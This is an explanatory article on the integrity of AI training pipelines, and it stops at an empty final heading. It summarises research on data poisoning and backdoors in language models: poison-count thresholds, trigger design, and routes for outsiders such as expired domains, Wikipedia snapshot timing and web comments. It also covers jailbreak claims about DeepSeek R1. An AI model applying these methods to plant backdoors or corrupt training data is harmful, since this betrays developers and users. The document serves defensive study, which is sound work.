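# Integrity of AI training pipelines as a joint safety and security requirement

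## What is a training pipeline, and what does its integrity mean?

A training pipeline is everything used to turn raw data into a deployed AI model: the data, the labels people attach to it, the code, the saved copies of the unfinished model, the machines, and the people who can change any of these. The pipeline has integrity when nobody has changed any of its parts secretly or without authorization. This idea of integrity comes from information security, where it also applies to bank records and ordinary programs.

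Integrity matters especially for AI because developers do not write a model's behavior down. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts these weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake on an example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions by hand. Anyone who can change the examples or the rule for scoring mistakes can therefore change the model.

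### How developers make a model

Most leading companies publish little about their pipelines, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in making a family of language models with up to 32 billion weights.

The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. The team removed spam, adult sites, pages in languages other than English and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates brought the number down to 9.7 billion. A small classifier, trained on examples of good text, then scored the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. About 3.15 billion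 web documents reached the final mix, roughly one for every eighty at the start. They supplied three quarters of the training text, and academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics pages and a little Wikipedia supplied the rest.

So the filter is worth protecting as well as the text. A page that scores well can count several times, and anyone who adjusts the scoring changes what the model reads without editing any pages. The filtering also depended partly on outside products, such as Google's Gemma 3, a model the team used to find PDFs containing private information.

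In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in all this text. The largest Olmo 3 model went through about 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage. Pretraining and two shorter phases, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text and one on long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips. They produced a base model, a trained model from which a developer starts further training. A base model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

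Post-training then improves the model, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. Developers first fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers. Then they use preference data, which records which of two answers a person or a model judged better. In the classic arrangement, developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this arrangement with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

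Olmo 3 differs from this in two places. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model in that step. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, a program checks whether the answer is right, so an attacker who wanted to corrupt the scores would have to tamper with the program or its answer key.

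Throughout training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes releasing a checkpoint from every major stage, from pretraining through DPO to reinforcement learning, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar release with one repository per post-training stage, so this sequence of stages was still in use in autumn 2026. Finally, the developer loads the last checkpoint onto servers, usually adds filters for harmful inputs and outputs, and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployed model receives before the user's message. Editing the system prompt can change the model's answers immediately without changing the weights.

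| Stage | What someone could alter | Who can ordinarily alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Public pages and code repositories | Anyone who publishes online; whoever runs the crawl |
| Filtering and mixing | Filter code, blocklists, quality classifiers, proportions of the mix | Data engineers; suppliers of outside classifiers |
| Pretraining | The finished dataset, training code, machines | Training engineers, system administrators, cloud providers, AI coding agents with write access |
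| Fine-tuning on examples | Requests and model answers | Staff, contractors, data vendors |
| Preference training | Comparisons, the reward model | Paid raters, users whose ratings the company collects, post-training staff |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, answer keys, checking programs | Post-training staff, vendors of tasks |
| Checkpoints | Files of weights | Anyone with write access to the storage; for a downloaded base model, its publisher |
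| Deployment | System prompt, filters, the copy of the weights in use | Product and infrastructure staff |

The people in the right-hand column often work for different organizations. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish the two halves of training mainly by who can change the data. Outsiders can reach pretraining data because so much of it is public, while most post-training data is private and takes an insider to change. User ratings are an exception, because a company that trains on thumbs-up clicks lets the public influence a small part of post-training.

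### Poisoning, backdoors and dispositions

Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant on three million recipe pages. A turnip enthusiast publishes 300 pages in which every dish for a lighthouse keeper contains turnips, and the company's crawler collects them. This is data poisoning, which means putting material into training data to change what the model learns. The absolute number of poisoned documents is 300, and the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, is 0.01 percent. If the company added another three million clean pages, the rate would halve but the number would stay the same. Whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the number matters greatly to defenders.

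The finished assistant recommends turnips when someone mentions a lighthouse, but otherwise behaves normally. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the input that brings out the planted behavior. Planted behavior that appears only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor, or sometimes a trojan.

To measure the backdoor, testers ask a hundred questions that mention lighthouses and count the answers in which turnips appear. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the planted behavior appears, and it depends on how many attempts each test allows. A backdoor that works in 20 percent of single attempts will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per test.

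A more ambitious enthusiast might want an assistant to favor turnips in every menu, shopping list and gardening tip. This would change the assistant's disposition, its general tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. If the assistant hid this tendency and used it to advance one turnip grower's business, it would have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the later input, because someone has to supply the trigger. An attacker who instills a disposition doesn't need to control the later input. But a disposition that isn't hidden shows up in ordinary use, and testers can find it by asking enough questions about vegetables.

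All of these attacks leave the company with a cooking assistant that works well but serves somebody else's purpose. Banerjee and Aarne call this subversion, and they separate it from sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. If a competitor corrupted the assistant's recipes so that it got oven temperatures wrong, that would be sabotage. They consider sabotage easier to notice, because developers measure performance all the time. That seems right for large losses. In a separate essay, Banerjee concedes that an attack could make a model perform worse in real use without changing its test scores, and that a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find the cause.

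### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security specialists try to protect three properties of information and systems. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists them as confidentiality (only authorized people can see the information), integrity (nobody improperly modifies or destroys it) and availability (the system works when people need it). Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example of each. A thief who copies a model's weights breaks confidentiality, an attacker who plants a backdoor breaks integrity, and one who floods a data center with traffic until it stops responding breaks availability.

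"Integrity" also has a broader use. For Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation is any interference that makes an AI system produce what the attacker wants, including misleading an intact model with a cleverly written web page after deployment. They also class some poisoning that only degrades a model as an attack on availability, whereas Banerjee and Aarne would call it sabotage and class it under integrity. Pipeline integrity is narrower than Vassilev and colleagues' usage. It concerns whether the data, weights and instructions are what the people responsible for them believe them to be.

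A pipeline can have integrity in this sense and still produce a bad model. If a developer openly chooses slanted data and has full authority to do so, the pipeline is intact. But authority alone is not enough, because the definition covers changes that are secret *or* unauthorized. An executive who is entitled to order a change but hides it from the colleagues and customers relying on the model has broken the pipeline's integrity.

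Theft and alteration are different problems because they need different access and harm different people. A thief needs read access to the weights. The owner's copy still works as before, and the danger comes from what the thief does with the stolen copy. Someone who alters a model needs write access to it or to something upstream, and the damage reaches everyone who uses the original. Olmo 3's weights, for example, are free to download, so there is no secret to steal, but every user still has reason to care whether the file is the one the institute trained and whether the training text was clean. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists theft and malicious modification as separate things that an insider might do.

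Protection against theft also does little against poisoning. A company could keep its weights on machines with no outside connection and still have trained them on text that an attacker posted on a public forum. Banerjee argues that the field has neglected integrity. The research organization RAND has produced a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee finds no equivalent for protecting them from alteration.

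### Why tampering is hard to see in a model

A programmer who wants a bank's payment software to skip the fraud check for one account has to write a line of code that does so. Version-control software records the changed line, its author and the time. In a well-run bank, a colleague reads the line before it goes live. This is a simple case of multi-party authorization, the rule that no change takes effect until at least two authorized people approve it. It works here because the colleague can understand what the line does.

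A poisoned model contains no such line. Training on the turnip pages changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and so does training on every other page. A reviewer who compares two checkpoints will find differences across billions of numbers even if no page was poisoned, and cannot tell from them what the assistant will do when someone mentions a lighthouse. The turnip text is readable in the training data, but the reviewer would have to find 300 pages among three million. Real collections run to billions of pages, and in one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

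*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) compares weights with the stored notes that some AI agents keep as memory. An engineer can inspect such notes one entry at a time and restore an earlier version, but according to the paper, weights allow neither. The claim about restoring is a little too strong, because a developer who has kept old checkpoints can return to one if they know when the poisoned data entered training. If that data came from the original web crawl, only a checkpoint from before the model trained on those pages is clean, and returning to it may mean repeating most of the training.

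Clumsier tampering leaves detectable traces. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker who sets weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and that one who adds random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, which developers log at each checkpoint. Engineers can also detect when someone has replaced the whole file with another model. They compute a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the one they recorded when training ended. But a matching checksum proves only that the file hasn't changed since then, so a model that learned a backdoor during training still passes. To rule out such a backdoor, the developer needs provenance for everything used to produce the model, which is a record, ideally verifiable, of where each asset came from and what anyone did to it.

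In AI, "safety" usually means preventing unintended harm, and "security" usually means resisting deliberate attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define the terms this way in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. A poisoned training set involves both safety and security, since a deliberate attack produces a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

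## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a model?

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks mostly by the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. A typical pretraining experiment let the attacker control 0.1 percent of the training text, whatever the size of the model. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed rate means more poisoned text for larger models. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model, calls for about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would have to supply 260 million of those tokens. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, models would become harder to poison as they grew, even if developers added no defenses.

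*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grew.

### The pretraining experiment

The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, using the same three numbers of poisoned documents. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

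The planted backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is useful to study because researchers can measure it in a base model, before any post-training. They had each model continue 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is on average, so it is low for fluent text and high for random text. An increase of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text.

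With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that the "near-constant" result still varied somewhat between model sizes. At 250 documents, the final increase was about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the others. At 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes, and their curves largely overlap.

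The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number needed under the old assumption.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
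| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model met one poisoned document in roughly every billion tokens, and still learned the backdoor.

Model size and data grew together in the main comparison, so two opposing effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might weaken the poison, while a bigger model might learn more from each poisoned document. The runs with half and double the text help separate these effects because they change only the amount of data. In the 600-million-weight model, the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model trained on half, the normal amount or double, so extra clean text did little at that size. Souly and colleagues did not repeat this check on the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. In those, the gibberish began after only about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may be why the runs with 100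 narrowly failed.

### Order, density and learning steps

Gibberish is a crude behavior, since the model loses its ability to write. The team therefore tried a more specific backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, instead of training new models. The success rates here count single attempts.

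The team varied the poison rate between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from three checkpoints, taken about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) held equal, the backdoor took hold equally fast in all three, so a longer history of clean training gave no protection.

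The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they filled a larger part of each training batch, up to half. A training program adjusts the model's weights once per batch, which in Pythia's case contains 1,024 examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples in a single batch contribute to only one adjustment, but they contribute to a hundred if they are spread over a hundred batches.

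This could also help explain why clean text dilutes the poison so little. Each scattered document produces its own adjustment to the model, and the clean text that follows never contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to undo what the model learned about the trigger. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because in the test with the three checkpoints, four batches made up entirely of poison were enough. Those batches contained about 4,100 examples but took only four steps. The researchers leave the idea as a hypothesis, and note that an outside attacker is unlikely to fill half a batch.

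They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate started near 100 percent in every version and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They compared only three mixtures and did not draw a general rule from them.

### Fine-tuning

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a formula to the results:

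attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks toward zero and n matters less. By this formula, poisoning a dataset of 100,000 examples takes only three or four more poisoned examples than poisoning one of 1,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is best treated as a summary of the range they tested.

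They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 percent of the largest. Reporting only these percentages would misleadingly suggest that the attack is a hundred times easier on the largest dataset.

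The number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it depends heavily on other training settings. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. In Llama, poison worked best when spread evenly through the dataset. Poison at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed, and poison at the end worked only if there was enough of it. When the learning rate fell toward zero over the run, as it often does in practice, poison at the end did almost nothing.

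### Why larger models may need fewer examples

Larger models generally learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, examined whether this makes larger models easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about a politician, or computer code that was safe in one year and vulnerable in the next. Every model got the same datasets, so any differences in the results came from the models.

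Larger models learned more of the bad behavior. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political slant (p = 0.02), but not for code (p = 0.13), the only backdoor of the three. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, with larger versions less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because Google trained those models on the outputs of a larger one, or because the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the code result also becomes significant, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they had already seen that Gemma 2 was the exception.

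Earlier evidence was mixed too. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion weights misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of the paper's experiments, which aimed to degrade a model's general performance.

Greater efficiency would fit the pretraining results, in which the 7- and 13-billion-weight models needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents than the smallest model. Bowen and colleagues also consider that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, which would explain the harmful answers but not a preference for switching into German. The lowest poison rate they tested was 0.5 percent, thousands of times higher than the rate in the 13-billion-weight pretraining run, so the trend may not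 hold at rates that low.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where a backdoor appears only because clean data was added.

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 poisoned examples, and it never showed the planted behavior, which was answering in German. They then trained it on the same 5,000 examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones of the same kind, and it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never otherwise. Twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4 percent of answers.

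The effect also appeared with more worrying behavior. In another experiment, the poison showed a model cheating on small tasks, and the researchers tested whether training on it led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With the trigger present, the untrained model gave such answers 4.3 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 6.7 percent after training on poison alone, and at 15.7 percent after training on a mixture with only a fifth as much poison. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed near that of the untrained model.

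Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. The poisoned examples always pair the trigger with a certain kind of task, so they don't establish which of the two goes with the planted trait. The model tends to connect the trait with the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where that task doesn't come up. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better explanation, and a trigger can appear in any conversation.

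They express the idea in a simple statistical model. The fraction of the trait that carries over is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 0.76. With only 250 poisoned examples, L could never exceed 0.14, however much clean data anyone added. Some minimum amount of poison is therefore still necessary. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean examples, it was about 500.

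A company that buys training data might test a vendor's dataset by training a trial model on that dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor itself by mixing in its own clean data. A trial is informative only if it uses the mixture that the real model will train on.

The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning, in two models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to pretraining. In the German experiment, adding still more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor again, once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. But the gibberish backdoor formed in the 13-billion-weight pretraining run even though the poison was far sparser, perhaps because that backdoor is much easier to learn.

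### How far the number 250 carries

Later work supports the idea of a threshold set by the absolute number of poisoned examples, at least for small attacks. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute, the attack's success rate rose from 1.7 percent with 10 poisoned examples to 100 percent with 25. This was a single series of runs, too coarse to show how sharp the jump is.

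Equal numbers of poisoned examples can have very unequal effects. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples they used. Attack success ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Most experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, use randomly generated or randomly chosen poison. An attacker who chooses examples carefully might therefore need fewer than 250 documents, and a developer who tests a model with random poison will tend to overestimate its resistance.

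No settled theory explains why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a very small network mathematically. When the poison rate is cut to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times stronger if the network cannot form new internal features during training, but only about three times stronger if it can, as modern networks do. Estimates based on simpler models therefore understate the danger. The analysis does not quite explain the pretraining result, in which the rate fell more than twentyfold and the trigger didn't get stronger.

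The percentage of poisoned documents still matters for some kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones became at predicting ordinary text. This gap grew as a power of the poison rate. Such damage is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, and sabotaging a larger model would take correspondingly more poisoned data.

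Changing a model's opinions may also take more poisoned documents than teaching it a reply to a rare phrase. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an attempt to make models prefer one named entity over another, with no trigger. In a model with 65 million weights, the preference rose by 3 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.001 percent, by 9.5 points at 0.01 percent and by 18.6 points at 0.1 percent. The number of poisoned documents rose along with the rate, so these figures don't show which of the two caused the increase. Still, the gradual increase looks different from a backdoor that is absent at 100 documents and fully present at 250. A likely reason is that a rare trigger appears nowhere else in the training text, while a well-known company or product appears in many clean documents that contradict the poisoned ones.

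Harder behaviors probably also need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted 2,500 short documents to make an agent run a malicious command. The finished agent ran it on just 1.4 percent of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise points out that the original result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

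It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. The largest model in the pretraining experiment had 13 billion weights and trained on 20 tokens per weight. Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion weights and trained on about 170 tokens per weight, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. If 250 documents were enough to poison Olmo 3, they would make up less than a ten-millionth of its pretraining text, but nobody has tested this. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared in a small simulation of it.

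The figure of 250 counts only the documents that reach the training run. If a filter catches 99 percent of an attacker's pages, the attacker would have to publish 25,000 for 250 to get through. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any page they control into the training data, not the number of pages required. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer instead of adding more.

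## Can outsiders get poisoned text into a training corpus?

To get 250 poisoned documents into a training run, an outsider has to publish them where a crawler will find them, and they have to pass the developer's filters. Research on this problem began with image datasets and Wikipedia and has since moved to ordinary web pages.

### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia copies

Most early work on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated how an attacker could gain that access.

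The large image datasets of the time were mostly lists of web addresses with captions. Storing and republishing billions of pictures would have been expensive and legally risky, so each user downloaded them from the original sites. But web addresses expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put a different picture there. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in any one of the ten datasets the team examined. One of them, COYO-700M, was vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some addresses had lapsed in that time.

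To test whether such small shares matter, the team altered a private copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They chose ten pictures and, for each one, replaced 1,000 images in the dataset, or 0.00025 percent. An image model trained on this copy mislabeled six of the ten. The team also bought some expired addresses, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found only a speculator who had bought an address and was showing an advertisement on it.

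Wikipedia had a different weakness. It forbids crawling of its live pages and instead publishes a full copy twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in that copy permanently. The team estimated that the schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to have slipped edits into 6.5 percent of English articles, and a median of 8.2 percent across other languages. The team acknowledges that blocks on suspicious accounts would have kept the real figures much lower.

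A dataset's publisher can prevent the image attack by releasing a checksum for every picture, so that the user's software can reject any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets added checksums after the team contacted their maintainers, and the team added an option to verify them to the most popular download program. But harmless changes such as resizing also alter a checksum. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could clean it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the copying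 process.

Checksums help only if someone has a trusted original to compare with. Ordinary web pages change all the time, and the team had no similar remedy for Common Crawl.

### Comments under other people's articles

Only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, come from Wikipedia, while about 97 percent come from Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied attacks on Common Crawl data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. An attacker can add text to websites they don't own, because many pages have a comment section. For example, someone who wanted to promote turnips could praise them in the comments under other people's stew recipes.

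The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. On their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, averaging 38 words, and processed the copies with the tools that the Olmo team used. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Then came the filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8 percent of the remaining pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what was left. Together, the filters let through 5.5 percent. The chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data is therefore

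0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

Most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, so an attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which is not many for automated software.

Other parts of the estimate overstate what an attacker could do. The 3.4 percent includes pages where visitors need an account to comment, and a separate count in the paper suggests that only about 23 percent of pages with comments accept them without one. Spam filters and moderators would also delete many comments. The researchers did not measure how many, because for ethical reasons they tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves. The comments are also much shorter than the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contain only about 3 percent as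 much text. Neither team tested whether that amount could plant a backdoor.

The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2 percent. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. A quality filter is therefore a poor defense against a false but well-written comment on a good page. The researchers suggest removing comments before filtering, or filtering them separately from the article.

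### Advertisements and rewritten text

Buying advertisements seems unlikely to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy them and they appear on reputable sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before the scripts that fetch the advertisements have run.

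The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs the scripts. Most of the slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's text. In 5.6 percent of slots, text did appear in the page itself, but it was Google's own topic links and stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser. Sponsored articles might be different, but the study left them out because a site's owner has to approve them.

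Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed all the filters. Gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of them, so this step would have destroyed nearly all the poison in the 250-document experiment. Answers to harmful requests survived in 70 percent of pages, but the trigger next to them survived in 6.7 percent. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Paraphrasing protects fairly well against backdoors with odd-looking triggers if the new text replaces the original, but it leaves most ordinary false claims in place.

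### What the comments do to a model

The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on the web part of Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per weight, and mixed in comments that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in which company came out ahead, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the answer the attacker favored. Clean models did so a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added to that rate, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary, unpoisoned assistant conversations.

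| Model size (weights) | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the lower poison rate, the effect was greater on larger base models. The largest model trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the same rate meant twenty times as many poisoned comments. This fits the earlier finding that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters.

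Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift and the largest about 14 percent. The comments in these runs had labels marking a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Without any such labels, the base models shifted almost as much, but the largest model kept none of the shift after fine-tuning.

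The amounts of poison were also large. If a comment has about 50 tokens, even the lower poisoning rate means about 10,000 comments in the largest model's training data. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many in, and they would shift the finished assistant by only 2.3 points.

### Training on a page and looking it up

Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a false claim on a web page can affect an answer even though no model has trained on it. News reports often call this poisoned training data too, but the remedies differ. Once the page is gone, the chatbot can no longer find it, whereas a model that learned the claim in training keeps it until the developer changes the weights.

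Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who published a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The post's title refers to training data, but the chatbots probably found the ranking through web search, since training a large model takes weeks.

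The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar confusion over Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. A person who goes by Pliny the Liberator had posted jailbreaks online, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Months later, Pliny got Qwen to produce obscene lyrics by having it find that text with its search tool. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while answering.

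### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The best-known claim that an outsider has poisoned a major language model also involves Pliny. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that a short request referring to Pliny's jailbreaks made DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drop its restrictions without using the internet. They concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from Pliny's public code repository during training.

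This may be true, since developers do train models on public code. But the only evidence is how R1 behaved. The post includes no training data and reports no control test, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. HiddenLayer, a security company, found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, so the request might have worked regardless of R1's training data. R1 could also have learned of Pliny's reputation from news stories and social media without training on the repository.

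Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, and use this as their example of integrity attacks already happening in the wild. They cite only the original post. The claim is a plausible guess until someone finds the text in DeepSeek's training data or runs a proper comparison.

### Propaganda sites

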